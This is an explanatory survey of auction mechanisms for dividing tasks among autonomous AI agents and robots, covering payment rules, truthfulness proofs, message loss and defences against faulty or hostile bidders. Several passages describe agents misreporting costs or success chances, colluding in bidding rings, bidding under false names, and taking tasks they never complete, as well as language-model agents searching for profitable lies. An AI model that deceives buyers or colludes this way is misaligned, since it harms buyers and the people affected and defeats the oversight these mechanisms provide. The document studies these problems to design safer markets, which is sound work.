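# Safety of auction-based task allocation among autonomous AI agents

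## What is a task auction, and what would make one safe?

In a task auction, agents bid to do a task, and a fixed rule chooses who does it and sets the payment. The agents here are AI programs that pursue a goal over many steps and can run code, search the web or call other programs. Most are now built on large language models. The buyer is the person, program or agent that wants the task done and pays for it. Each bidding agent has an operator, the person or firm that runs it and keeps its earnings.

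Task auctions are a way to decide which agent should do which task. One agent might write good database code and cost little to run, another might be slow and expensive but better at proofs, and a third might have access to a medical archive. Tasks vary too, and nobody knows which agent suits which task at what cost. Matching them would be hard even with full information. *COALESCE* (2025), a framework in which language-model agents outsource parts of their work to one another, classes task allocation as NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly.

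### The Contract Net Protocol

The standard procedure for such bidding comes from *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980), which considered a network of computers ("nodes") working together on one large problem. Nodes with tasks to hand out had to find suitable idle nodes, while idle nodes looked for suitable tasks. Smith called this the connection problem and modelled his solution on contracting. The node that hands out a task is its manager, and the node that carries it out is its contractor. These roles apply only to that task, and a node is often manager of one contract and contractor on another at the same time.

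Smith's worked example is a simulated network of sensors and processors that maps vehicle traffic. Node 25 can process data but has no sensors, so it broadcasts a task announcement. The announcement briefly describes the task, states who may bid (nodes with a sensor, located in area A), lists what a bid must contain, and sets a deadline. Each sensor node checks for itself whether it is eligible. It ranks the announcements it has received by distance to the manager, and bids to the nearest manager shortly before the deadline. Node 42's bid gives its position and its three sensors. Node 25 then picks bidders that together cover its area with a good mix of sensors, and sends them awards. The award to node 42 names the two sensors it should use. A contractor can send interim reports during the work, and sends a final report with the result at the end.

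A contractor may also subcontract by splitting its task and announcing the pieces, which makes it the manager of those smaller contracts. Smith treated this as a normal part of the protocol. If a manager cancels a contract, the contractor must stop its own work and any subcontracts. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again. Bids are binding, and a node may have several open at once, so it can win more work than it can start and have to queue it. Smith accepted this drawback to keep the number of messages down. A manager that already knows the right node can skip the bidding and send the award directly.

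*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) still uses the protocol as its example of an explicit auction-based one. *COALESCE* restates the protocol's steps for language-model agents, but criticizes it because it can congest large networks and handles failed tasks crudely.

A more basic limitation is that bids in Smith's network describe abilities but include no price, because all the nodes serve the same problem solver and none gains by winning. Node 42 therefore has no reason to claim a fourth sensor it doesn't have. An operator who keeps the earnings could profit from such a false claim, so an auction among agents with separate operators needs payments, as well as rules that still work when bidders act in their own interest.

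### Costs, chances and payments

Suppose a buyer values a working software repair at $10. Agent A would spend $3 on computing to attempt it; this is its cost. Its success probability, the chance that it completes the task correctly if it tries, is 0.9. Agent B has a cost of $1 and a success probability of 0.4. On average, an attempt by A creates $9 of value for $3, a gain of $6, while an attempt by B creates $4 for $1, a gain of $3. The efficient allocation is the assignment with the greatest total value minus total cost, so here the task goes to A, although B is cheaper. *IEMAS* (2026), an auction design for routing requests to language-model agents, has the same objective, which it calls total social welfare. The payment does not affect this total because it only moves money from the buyer to an operator.

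A mechanism is an allocation rule together with a payment rule. It is truthful if honest reporting is each agent's best strategy whatever the others report. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026) requires this property when bidders know nothing about each other's costs, because they would otherwise have no basis for deciding what to bid. Economists have proved that certain payment rules make truthful reporting of costs the best strategy, under assumptions that language-model agents may not meet.

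Two further properties concern who can lose money. The first, voluntary participation, means that an honest agent does not expect to lose money by taking part. If the buyer pays only for success, A needs at least $3.33 per success to cover its $3 cost on average, and B needs $2.50. A buyer who chose the lower of these two honest prices would hire B, the wrong agent. The second property, no loss for the buyer, means that the buyer never pays more than the value it receives. In the example, a payment of up to $10 due only on success meets this condition, but a $4 fee paid in advance violates it whenever the repair fails.

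Buyers also commonly set a reserve price, which is the most they will pay, and fix it independently of the bids. If the limit rose with the bids, agents could raise it by bidding higher.

### Markets and central routers

The obvious alternative to an auction is a central router, a single program that assigns tasks without bids. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes control by one such program as the dominant way to combine AI components today. The classic argument against it comes from economics. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that the knowledge a central planner would need exists only in pieces, each held by a different person. Prices let people act on their own piece without anyone having to collect the whole.

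*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) turns this into a simple model of AI agents. A buyer can use a strong, expensive agent or a weak, cheap one, and each agent knows before bidding whether it can solve the task. The buyer pays only for success and picks the cheapest agent that says it can do the task. Suppose the repair is worth $10, and an attempt costs $4 with the strong agent and $1 with the weak one. Both agents can solve half of all tasks, only the strong one can solve another 30%, only the weak one can solve 10%, and neither can solve the last 10%. The average gain is $4 from always using the strong agent, $5 from always using the weak one, and $4 from always running both. The auction yields $7.20, because it uses the weak agent whenever that agent can solve the task, uses the strong one when only it can, and spends nothing on tasks neither can solve. Fradkin and Krishnan prove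 that in this model the market never does worse than the three fixed rules, and does strictly better if those rules ever pick the wrong agent, pay for a redundant one or pay for an attempt that cannot succeed.

The auction's advantage comes entirely from information. The three rules that lose ignore everything about the particular task, and a router with the same information as the agents would do just as well as the auction. Fradkin and Krishnan accept that perfect self-knowledge is a strong assumption, but argue that agents need only know something about their fit that the buyer does not. They also respond to the objection that only a handful of frontier models exist and anyone can test them. Their first answer is that performance on a given task is hard to predict even for a well-known model. Their stronger answer is that an agent is a model plus its tools, its working environment and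 its operator's data, and a router run by someone else has no information about a private archive or another firm's spare capacity. But agents may not know these things about themselves either, and the six models in *MarketBench* forecast their own success poorly.

Experiments partly support using markets. In the system of Gemp and colleagues, each agent buys the unfinished work from the one before it, improves it and sells it on; the last agent collects the reward for a correct answer. On a research task where agents had access to separate document collections, a market of small models succeeded 73.4% of the time, compared with 48.4% for a single controller using the same small model. A controller using a much stronger model reached 78.8% but cost about ten times as much per task as the market. On HotpotQA, a test of questions that require combining facts from several texts, the market tied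 with the small-model controller (85.0% against 84.8%) but cost about eight times as much.

The research-task result also depended on how the agents learned to bid. With a different learning algorithm, the same market fell to 40%, below the controller it was meant to beat. Gemp and colleagues still relied on a central model, which scored each agent's relevance before the bidding in both tests. In a simulated chain of translation steps with one agent per step, buyers without rivals offered almost nothing, so the earlier agents could not cover their costs and the chain collapsed. Adding rival agents revived it.

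*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) reports a milder result for an auction that assigns single reasoning steps to different models and tools. Across five main benchmarks, the auction did better than or about as well as routers, single models and cascades, which try models one after another.

### "Virtual Agent Economies"

The broadest proposal for agent markets extends well beyond single workflows. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade with one another at a speed and scale that people cannot supervise directly. They call the resulting set of linked digital markets a sandbox economy. They think that, by default, it will arise by accident and trouble inside it will spread easily to the human economy, so they want people to design it deliberately.

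Their reason for using markets is close to Hayek's. Agents will belong to many users and organisations, no party will see the state of the whole system, and weighing everyone's preferences would overwhelm any single coordinator. So they propose auctions for shared resources such as computing power, data sets and priority in a queue. Each user's agent would start with the same budget of a virtual currency, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The outcome counts as fair if no user would prefer another user's resources and leftover currency to their own. If one agent answers a user with help from a second, which relied on a third, they want credit to pass back along the chain so that each earns according to what it contributed.

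Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that, even with equal budgets, a more capable agent can get more out of the same money by bidding better. They also cite the 2010 "flash crash", widely blamed on automated trading, as a warning about markets that move faster than people can react. They expect to combine markets with central oversight rather than replace it. They support their design with arguments from economics and related research, and pilot schemes are still to come.

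In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, three of the same researchers apply the idea to tasks. They doubt that central registries of agents' skills and records can scale, and favour market hubs where buyers advertise tasks, agents bid, and buyers check the bidders' digital certificates before signing a contract. They sensibly prefer direct assignment for short, routine, low-stakes tasks, where negotiating and checking can cost more than the task is worth.

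### Why efficiency is not enough

Even an efficient allocation rule can choose the wrong agent if it is given inaccurate numbers. If agent B in the repair example claims a success probability of 0.95 instead of 0.4, the same rule computes a gain of $8.50 and assigns B the task, so the buyer hires an agent that will probably fail.

The sum also leaves out harm to people outside the deal. Suppose two agents are equally likely to succeed, but one spends an extra 50 cents making sure its repair does not expose customers' data. If the buyer does not bear the harm of a leak, the careless agent looks more efficient and wins. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, warn that this could start a race to the bottom, in which careful agents lose their place in the market because safety checks make them slower and more expensive. They suggest safety certificates that command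 a higher price, and charges for actions that harm others, but concede that the cost of such harm is often hard to estimate in advance.

An efficient auction can also concentrate work in one model. If a model is slightly better value on most tasks, it wins most of them, and a flaw in it then affects all that work at once. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero argue more generally that very efficient delegation networks become brittle without spare capacity and variety.

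### The properties of a safe task auction

A safe task auction first requires honest reports, so no agent should gain by misstating its cost or its probability of success. A truthful mechanism produces honest reports of whatever information it asks agents for, provided they know the truth and act on their incentives.

Work should also go to agents able to do it. Honesty alone does not ensure this, because an agent may sincerely overrate itself. Some designs therefore do not simply trust agents' self-assessments. In *IEMAS*, the platform makes its own predictions before each auction, because a language-model agent's cost, speed and quality vary even on similar tasks. Zhou and colleagues adjust agents' stated confidence before comparing them.

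The auction should withstand collusion and fake identities. Truthfulness protects against an agent that lies alone, but it does not by itself stop bidding rings or false-name bids. In a bidding ring, a group of bidders coordinate their bids to raise what the buyer pays. False-name bids are bids that one operator enters under extra identities. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* formally requires that no agent can increase its profit by bidding under several names. Other proposals work outside the auction rule. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes that some participants prove a unique human is behind an account, and *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes searching transaction records for signs of price-fixing. Gemp and colleagues leave malicious bidding and collusion to future work, so their success rates are for markets in which nobody was trying to cheat.

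A safe auction should limit losses for both operators and buyers. Voluntary participation only guarantees that operators don't lose money on average. Agent A, paid $3.33 per success, breaks even over many tasks but still loses $3 on every failure. A buyer can lose far more than the payment, since an agent hired for a $10 repair might delete a database. For high-stakes tasks, *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that agents put down a deposit beforehand, which goes to the injured party or an insurance pool if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence.

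Finally, responsibility should remain traceable when agents pass work on. Smith's managers know their own contractors, but a buyer three subcontracts away may not know who did the work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero worry that agents in long chains will pass on instructions without judging them, so that a small misunderstanding at the start leads to harm at the end and nobody is clearly responsible. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes admitting an agent to the market only once its digital identity is tied to a legally identified owner, and keeping tamper-proof logs that trace a harm back to the decision that caused it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which binds an agent to a responsible human, from delegation, which gives the agent limited authority for a limited time. In its example, Alice owns an agent and allows it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. If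 that agent hires a second one during this period and the trade goes wrong, investigators can use the records to identify Alice and the second agent's operator. The contract or a court would then determine how to divide the loss between them.

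## How do auctions divide many tasks among many agents?

When an auction offers several tasks, the resources an agent needs for one task often depend on which others it wins. An agent that has just read through a large code base can fix a second bug in it with little extra work, whereas two urgent jobs for different clients may force its operator to rent a second machine. Koenig, Tovey and colleagues (2006), in *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination*, call these effects positive and negative synergies. Auction designs differ in how fully bids can reflect these synergies, and in how many messages and how much computing they need.

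Researchers developed most of the designs below for teams of robots, usually to minimize distance travelled. In a simple example, agent R starts at 0 on a line and agent S starts at 10. Each task is a point on the line that one of them must visit. Neither has to return to its start, and the goal is the smallest total distance. The agents make no payments. Each bids the distance it calculates it would have to travel, and the lowest bid wins.

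### Separate auctions

The simplest design auctions each task separately, all at the same time. Suppose the tasks are at 4 and 5.5. R bids 4 and 5.5 for them, and S bids 6 and 4.5. R wins the task at 4, S wins the task at 5.5, and together they travel 8.5. But R could have continued from 4 to 5.5 by travelling only 1.5 more, for a total of 5.5. The bids don't reflect this because each agent bids on each task as if it were its only one.

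Koenig and colleagues prove that the waste from separate auctions has no upper limit. In their example, *n* robots each stand at distance *x* from a target of their own, and the targets lie in a row one unit apart. Separate auctions send every robot to its own target, for a total distance of *nx*. A single robot could go to its own target and then continue along the row, travelling only *x* + *n* − 1. With ten robots and a distance of 1,000, the totals are 10,000 and 1,009.

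### Sequential single-item auctions

A sequential single-item auction assigns one task per round. In each round, every agent bids on all the remaining tasks. Its bid for a task is how much that task would lengthen its shortest route through the tasks it has already won. The agent with the lowest bid wins that task.

With tasks at 4 and 5.5, R wins round one with the lowest bid, 4 for the nearer task. In round two, R bids 1.5 for the other task and wins again, since S still bids 4.5. The total is 5.5, the lowest possible.

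The procedure never takes back an award, so it can lead to more total travel than necessary. If the second task were at −5 instead of 5.5, R would again win the task at 4 with a bid of 4. R would then have to travel another 9 to reach −5, but S would have to travel 15, so R would win that task too and travel 13 in all. Sending S to 4 and R to −5 would reduce the total to 11. The auction cannot find this assignment because it gives the task at 4 to R, the lower bidder.

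Koenig and colleagues prove a limit on such losses. The total distance is never more than twice the best possible, and they give a case where it is 1.5 times the best. The factor of two comes from return trips. A place is covered if it is an agent's start or a task that somebody has won. If *d* is the shortest distance from any covered place to any remaining task, the agent responsible for that covered place could add a return trip of length 2*d* to the new task, so the winning bid is at most 2*d*. The sum of *d* over all rounds is no more than the length of the shortest network that links every task to some agent. The best routes also form such a network, so they are at least as long. *Auction algorithm sensitivity for multi-robot task allocation* (2023) proves the same factor for a version that builds the final routes with a simple graph search.

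The guarantee requires little communication or computation. Each agent sends only its lowest bid, and sends a new one only when an agent wins the task it was bidding on. Ten agents and 20 tasks therefore need at most 200 bids, no more than separate auctions do. Finding the shortest route through many points is NP-hard, but the factor of two still holds if each agent just inserts the new task into its existing route where it adds the least length.

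The proof assumes that the cost between any two points is the same for every agent and in both directions, and that a detour never costs less than the direct route. It doesn't cover agents with different costs for the same work, like the two bidders for the software repair.

### Combinatorial auctions

A combinatorial auction lets agents bid on bundles of tasks. For the tasks at positions 4 and −5, R bids 4 for the first, 5 for the second and 13 for both, while S bids 6, 15 and 15 respectively. The auctioneer compares every way of covering both tasks and chooses the lowest total, 11, which sends S to 4 and R to −5.

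This precision takes a lot of computation. With 20 tasks there are 1,048,575 possible bundles, and an agent must solve a routing problem to price each one. Choosing the winners is also hard, even if agents bid on only a few bundles. Once the auctioneer accepts a bundle, it must reject every other bundle that shares a task with it, so it cannot judge bids one at a time. Finding the set of bundles that covers each task exactly once at the lowest total bid is an NP-hard problem called set partitioning. Approximate methods exist, but they don't guarantee the best result. The lack of a guarantee also matters when the auction involves payments. The VCG mechanism pays each winner for the benefit its presence brings to everyone else, and in general it makes truthful bidding an agent's best strategy only if the auctioneer finds the exact optimum.

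| Design | Most bids, 10 agents and 20 tasks | Worst total, relative to the best | Tasks at 4 and 5.5 | Tasks at 4 and −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate auctions | 200 | no limit | 8.5 | 13 |
| Sequential single-item | 200 | 2 times | 5.5 | 13 |
| Combinatorial | 10,485,750 | always the best | 5.5 | 11 |

The sequential auction seems sensible for most purposes. Koenig and colleagues report that in earlier experiments it came close to the best total and did much better than separate auctions.

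### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

In the designs so far, either an auctioneer collects the bids or all agents hear one another. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents a method that needs neither, for fleets of autonomous vehicles that can communicate only with their neighbours. Its consensus-based bundle algorithm alternates between two phases.

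In the bidding phase, each agent builds an ordered list of tasks. It adds one task at a time, picking whichever raises its score most given the tasks already on the list, and it may only add a task if its bid beats the best bid it knows of. In the consensus phase, neighbours exchange tables that record who holds each task and at what bid. If an agent finds it has been outbid on a task, it drops that task. It also drops every task it added later, because it calculated those bids assuming it would do the lost one. The phases repeat until nothing changes.

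Choi and colleagues prove that the final assignment gives no task to two agents and achieves at least half of the best possible total score. On a fixed network with synchronized exchanges, the agents reach the same assignment as a central program that repeatedly awards the best remaining pairing of agent and task. The number of rounds is at most the number of tasks to be assigned multiplied by the number of links between the two most distant agents. Assigning 20 tasks among agents at most three links apart therefore takes at most 60 rounds.

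These proofs require diminishing returns, meaning that winning one task must never make another worth more to the same agent. Plain travel distance breaks this condition. With tasks at 4 and 5.5, R takes 4 first and then bids 1.5 for 5.5, while S takes 5.5 first and then bids 1.5 for 4. When they compare tables, each has lost its first task to the other's bid of 1.5, so each drops both tasks. If they keep exchanging tables in step, they cycle through such reversals and never settle. Designers can avoid this problem by choosing a suitable score, such as a reward that shrinks the later a task is finished, but then the agents no longer minimize distance. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) calls the bundle algorithm a widely adopted baseline but criticizes it for treating tasks as independent. Its agents bid on groups of nearby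 tasks instead.

### Lost messages and broken robots

All these guarantees assume that messages arrive. *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments* (Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge, 2020) compared six auction algorithms in simulation, with communication ranging from perfect to nonexistent, and included experiments on real quadrotors. Many of the algorithms performed about equally well when every message arrived, but they got worse in different ways as messages were lost, and the best choice depended on the quality of the link. In one typical failure, a robot confirms its award but the confirmation is lost, so the auctioneer does the task as well. Repeating earlier awards in later rounds was an easy improvement. Duplicate work may only waste some of a robot's battery power, but it does real damage when two software agents both send the same payment.

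In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) measured how message loss affects a version of the bundle algorithm in which agents act on messages as they arrive. Before moving, four simulated robots on a 19-by-19 grid had to agree on which of them would visit each of ten targets. An allocation was complete if every target appeared exactly once in the robots' routes, and stable if it then stayed the same through a series of further checks. When every message arrived, the algorithm reached a complete allocation in all 100 scenarios and a stable one in 98. When half of the messages were lost at random, it reached a complete allocation in 35 and a stable one in 9. The robots bid by travel distance, so the convergence proof did not cover them even with perfect communication.

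Two rival methods produced complete and stable allocations in all 100 scenarios at the same loss rate. In one, each robot independently computes the whole team's assignment and keeps its own share, so there were no bids to lose in this test. In the other, robots predict what their teammates will do and exchange plans to correct mistakes. Both methods require robots to work out one another's costs from their positions. Agents that belong to different operators and have private costs cannot do this, so these two methods, the most robust in the comparison, are of little use to them.

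Lott and Honary also ran 112,500 simulations in which robots reallocated targets while moving. Averaged over 24 kinds of poor communication, the bundle algorithm's longest route was 26.9 steps, about 10% longer than the best method's 24.5. Its total travel was 95.7 steps, 43% more than the best total of 67.0. Even the method with the fewest duplicate visits wasted more than one per ten-target mission, because robots that miss a completion report go to the target anyway.

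Computing time depended heavily on how far ahead the robots planned. When they had to allocate 50 targets before setting off, the bundle algorithm took a median of 310 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for the method in which each robot solves the whole assignment. When the robots planned only two targets ahead and replanned on the move, the bundle algorithm was faster, taking 0.26 seconds of computing per mission compared with 0.96 for the other method.

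Breakdowns are easier to handle, provided they are noticed. In Koenig and colleagues' scheme, all robots re-auction their unvisited targets whenever one of them finds its path blocked. The survey *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (2022) describes auctioneers that can cope with some failures because they keep monitoring a task after awarding it, much as Smith's managers did.

When tasks have deadlines, it is harder to notice that agents are falling behind. Francos, Garces and colleagues (2025) point out in *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment* that expired tasks leave the queue just as finished ones do. If five tasks arrive every minute and each expires after ten minutes, at most about 50 can be waiting, even if the agents complete none of them. An operator who watches the queue's length would see nothing wrong. Francos and colleagues therefore also count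 all failures since the start, and call a system stable only if the expected total stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs.

### Faulty and hostile bidders

Economists worry about bidders who misreport their costs. Koenig and colleagues set this worry aside because the designer of a robot team controls both the auction and the robots' objectives. This assumption is reasonable for robots with one owner, but a single broken sensor can still make a robot bid the wrong cost and cause the auction to fail.

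Suppose a third agent, F, joins the line at position 100 with a faulty sensor that always reads a distance of zero. F bids 0 for the tasks at 4 and 5.5 and wins both. If F can move, it travels 96 to do work that R could have done by travelling 5.5. If F cannot move, nobody does the tasks. The factor-of-two guarantee does not apply here because it holds only when bids match the real travel distances.

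F's false bids do damage further afield in the bundle algorithm, because agents accept the best bid they receive and pass it on across the network. Honest agents then drop the tasks they have lost, along with every task they added afterwards. The algorithm limits how many tasks an agent may hold, but each agent applies the limit to itself, and a faulty or hostile one may ignore it. A hostile agent can also keep bidding on tasks it has lost, which can stop the others from ever reaching agreement.

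These designs do not penalize low bids. If winners received their bids as payment, F's operator would earn nothing for a journey of 96 and would have good reason to repair the sensor. However, payment would not deter someone who wants the tasks to fail.

The 2025 study by Francos and colleagues simulates such an attack with real ride-request data from San Francisco. A central dispatcher assigns passengers to vehicles according to reported location, so a false location works like a false low bid. The hostile vehicles claim to be near waiting passengers, receive the assignments and never turn up. Cancellations continued but the queue stayed bounded, so the usual measure of a healthy system did not reveal the attack. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites earlier work that found multi-robot task allocation lacks authentication and has no guarantees against agents that behave arbitrarily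 or maliciously.

### Defences and what they can tolerate

One approach is to record each agent's conduct. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of evidence about each vehicle: whether its reported position matches an independent reference, and what happened to the requests it received. A completed pickup counts in a vehicle's favour. If a request expires, the last vehicle assigned to it gets a penalty, and so does any earlier vehicle that should have reached the passenger in time but did not. The second penalty catches vehicles that repeatedly attract requests and delay them before the dispatcher reassigns them. Strong evidence of misconduct of either kind is enough to remove a vehicle permanently, but a vehicle counts as cooperative only if both kinds of evidence agree.

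They tested this with 35 honest vehicles on a network of 1,026 intersections, against attackers who coordinated their lies and knew how the dispatcher chose vehicles. Attackers who kept their false positions close to their true ones could still destabilize the service, and were hard to detect from location data alone. Their unfinished work revealed them, and removing them restored stable service. However, vehicles under suspicion keep receiving requests until the evidence is strong enough, so some passengers are let down before an attacker is removed. The defence also depends on every vehicle having one permanent identity, because an attacker who could return under a new name would start again with a clean record.

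A second approach relies on robots reporting one another. In *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023), robots send signed accusations through the network, and each robot builds a blocklist by running the same kind of matching algorithm on the accusations it has received. The method assumes that honest robots accuse only hostile ones, so either the accuser or the accused, or both, must be hostile. The connectivity the network needs depends on the actual number of hostile robots, so a team with few of them needs fewer links. To use this method in an auction, a robot would have to be certain that a rival's bid was false. That may be possible when the bid depends on a position the robot can see, but hardly when it depends on another agent's private computing costs.

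Other methods use physical evidence from the radio signals between robots. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* that, under assumptions they call mild, a team can coordinate despite any number of malicious robots. The system's designer must choose between near-optimal coordination and speed, because robots need time to become confident about whom to trust. In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026), each robot ignores an incoming link until the evidence for trusting that link is strong enough. This excludes all compromised links with whatever probability the user chooses, as long as the trust signal is better than chance and the task can tolerate a finite number of dropped links. Neither method is specific to auctions. In an auction, the second would ignore bids from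 honest newcomers, even low ones, until there was enough evidence to trust them.

Software agents that bid over the internet offer no comparable radio evidence, so the record of completed work is the most promising of these defences in their case. It works against agents that take tasks and fail to do them, but not against an agent that exaggerates what the work costs, because that agent could finish every task and keep a perfect record.

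## When does honesty about costs pay?

When each agent has its own operator, the payment rule has to make honesty worthwhile. Suppose a buyer wants one task done, and agents A, B and C can do it at costs of $30, $50 and $70. If the buyer paid the lowest bidder its own bid, A would make no profit by bidding $30, so it would bid higher. In a second-price auction, the lowest bidder still wins, but the buyer pays it the amount of the lowest losing bid. If all three bid honestly, A wins, receives $50 and makes a $20 profit.

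### The second-price proof

Suppose an agent has cost *c* and the lowest bid among its rivals is *p*. If the agent bids less than *p*, it wins, is paid *p* and earns *p* − *c*. If it bids more than *p*, it loses and earns nothing. Its bid therefore determines whether it wins, but doesn't affect how much it is paid if it does. Winning is profitable when *p* is above *c* and loses money when *p* is below *c*, so the agent does best by bidding exactly *c*, which makes it win in the first case and lose in the second.

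Suppose a task would cost agent A $30 and agent B $50, and the winner is paid the lowest competing bid, *p*. Overbidding changes the result only when *p* lies between the agent's cost and its inflated bid, and then the agent misses a profitable task. If A bids $45, it still wins and receives $50, but if it bids $60, B wins and A misses a $20 profit. Underbidding changes the result only when *p* lies between the low bid and the agent's true cost, and then the agent wins at a loss. If B bids $25, it beats A and receives $30 for a task that costs it $50.

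This argument holds whatever the rivals' costs are and whether or not they bid honestly, so honest bidding is a dominant strategy. The economist William Vickrey published the idea in 1961. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom (2004) ask why academics like his design so much when hardly anyone uses it. One virtue they list is that bidders have no reason to spend money investigating their competitors. The proof still holds with a reserve price, which works like one more rival bid. With a reserve of $45, A would receive $45.

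The proof shows that a bidder never gains by lying, but many lies don't cost the bidder anything. B loses the auction with any bid above $30, so it could bid $69, and A would then receive $69. An honest B has no reason to do this, but a bidding ring could give it one. A buyer that runs the auction itself can also cheat by inventing a rival bid of $31, which saves it $19, so the operators have to trust whoever opens the bids.

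### Payments for many tasks

The VCG mechanism extends this rule to any number of tasks. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the lowest total reported cost and then pays each winner

*payment = least total cost without this agent − the other winners' cost in the chosen allocation.*

With a single task, the least cost without A is $50 and there are no other winners, so A receives $50 as before.

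In the robot example, R is at 0, S is at 10 and the tasks are at 4 and −5. If each unit of distance costs $1, the cheapest allocation sends S to 4 for $6 and R to −5 for $5, a total of $11. Without R, S would have to do both tasks for $15, so under the rule R receives $15 − $6 = $9. Without S, R would do both for $13, so S receives $13 − $5 = $8. After costs, R earns $4 and S earns $2, which is how much each one's presence lowers the total cost.

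This is also why the mechanism is truthful. An agent's profit is the lowest total cost without it, minus the sum of its own true cost and the others' reported costs in the chosen allocation. The agent cannot influence the first amount, so it profits most when the second is as small as possible, and the auctioneer minimizes that sum if the agent reports honestly. If R exaggerates its cost for the task at −5, reporting $8 instead of $5, the cheapest allocation appears to be R doing both tasks for $13. R then receives $15, spends $13 and earns $2, half of what it would have earned by reporting honestly.

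### When VCG overpays

The buyer in the robot example pays $17 for work that costs $11. Such premiums can become very large when a job needs several agents in sequence. For example, a job might take either twenty specialists working together at $1 each or one generalist working alone for $22. VCG hires the specialists. Without any one of them the buyer would need the generalist, so each specialist receives 22 − 19 = $3. The buyer pays $60 for work that costs the specialists $20 and that the generalist would have done for $22. If the job is worth $30 to the buyer, VCG leaves the buyer with a $30 loss, even though the bids are honest and the allocation is efficient.

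If a chain of *k* agents costs *C* in total and the best alternative costs *D*, the buyer pays *C* + *k*(*D* − *C*) under VCG. *Frugal path mechanisms* (2002) drew attention to this problem in networks where a buyer purchases a route whose links have different owners. In some of its simple cases, the buyer pays many times the true cost even when another route is almost as cheap. Other truthful mechanisms don't solve the problem, because for each one there is a set of costs at which the buyer pays at least *C* + *k*(*D* − *C*)/2. Typical premiums are smaller. On the graph of routes between internet networks, the average VCG premium is 44% when every link costs the same.

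More competition can even raise what the buyer pays. Suppose a job has two parts, two generalists will each do the whole job for $10, and one specialist will do the first part for $1. Nobody offers the second part alone, so a generalist wins and receives $10. If another specialist then offers the second part for $1, the true cost falls to $2, but each specialist receives $10 − $1 = $9, so the buyer pays $18. Ausubel and Milgrom describe the same effect in auctions that sell goods, where an extra bidder can reduce the seller's revenue to zero. They prove that this cannot happen if the goods are substitutes for every bidder, and that a single bidder who wants only a complete package is enough to make it possible.

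A buyer who dislikes these payments has little room to adjust them. Ausubel and Milgrom also give a version of an older theorem showing that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only mechanism in which agents report their values directly, honesty is a dominant strategy, the allocation is always efficient, and losers neither pay nor receive anything.

### When the allocation is only roughly right

The exact optimum that VCG requires is often too hard to compute. Applying VCG's payment formula to the result of a fast approximate method instead can go wrong, as the robot example shows.

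The sequential auction gives R both tasks. R spends $13, receives $15 under the VCG formula and earns $2. If R instead claims in the first round that the task at 4 would cost it $7 rather than $4, its $5 bid for the task at −5 becomes the lowest and wins. S then wins the task at 4 in the second round with a bid of $6. R now receives $15 − $6 = $9 for work that costs it $5, so the lie doubles its profit to $4 and reduces the total cost from $13 to $11. Because VCG payments give each agent a stake in the total cost, an agent that notices the auction's mistake profits by correcting it, which it can do only by lying.

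Nisan and Ronen (2011) prove in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* that, for a broad class of problems in which agents divide up tasks at the lowest total cost, any approximate method that stays truthful with VCG payments must sometimes produce results arbitrarily far from the best.

Other lies may be less helpful than R's. In Nisan and Ronen's simplest example, a faulty rule sells an item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Alice, who values the item most, wants to bid just below Bob. Bob then wants to bid below Alice, and Carol, who values the item least, may win it. No bidder has a dominant strategy, and the result depends on what each bidder believes about the others.

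Their remedy is to let agents correct the method openly. Along with its true costs, an agent submits an appeal, which suggests different inputs for the method to try. The mechanism runs the method on the original reports and on each suggestion, compares the results using the reported costs, and keeps the best. For example, R could report honestly and ask the auctioneer to try a first bid of $7 from R. If the agents are honest, the result is never worse than what the method would produce without appeals. This guarantee of honesty is weaker than making honesty a dominant strategy, because it holds as long as an agent knows of no lie that would beat an honest report with an appeal. Language-model agents that can search for such lies could presumably also write the appeals.

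### Finishing as early as possible

A buyer may care more about time than total cost. When agents work in parallel, the job is finished when the last agent finishes, a time called the makespan. Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, asked how well a truthful mechanism can minimize the makespan. In their model, each agent privately knows how long it would need for each task, and its cost is the time it spends working.

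VCG is truthful here, but it minimizes the agents' total working time, when the goal is to finish all the tasks as early as possible. It amounts to a separate second-price auction for each task, so every task goes to whichever agent is fastest at it. Suppose there are ten tasks and ten agents, and one agent needs 60 minutes for any task while the others need 61. The fastest agent wins all ten tasks and finishes after 600 minutes, whereas giving each agent one task would have taken 61 minutes.

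With *n* agents, VCG's makespan is at most *n* times the best possible. VCG minimizes total working time, so its total is no larger than that of the schedule with the best makespan. That schedule's total is at most *n* times its makespan, because each of the *n* agents works at most that long. VCG's makespan cannot exceed its own total, so it is within the same bound. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism, meaning one that makes no random choices, can guarantee a smaller ratio.

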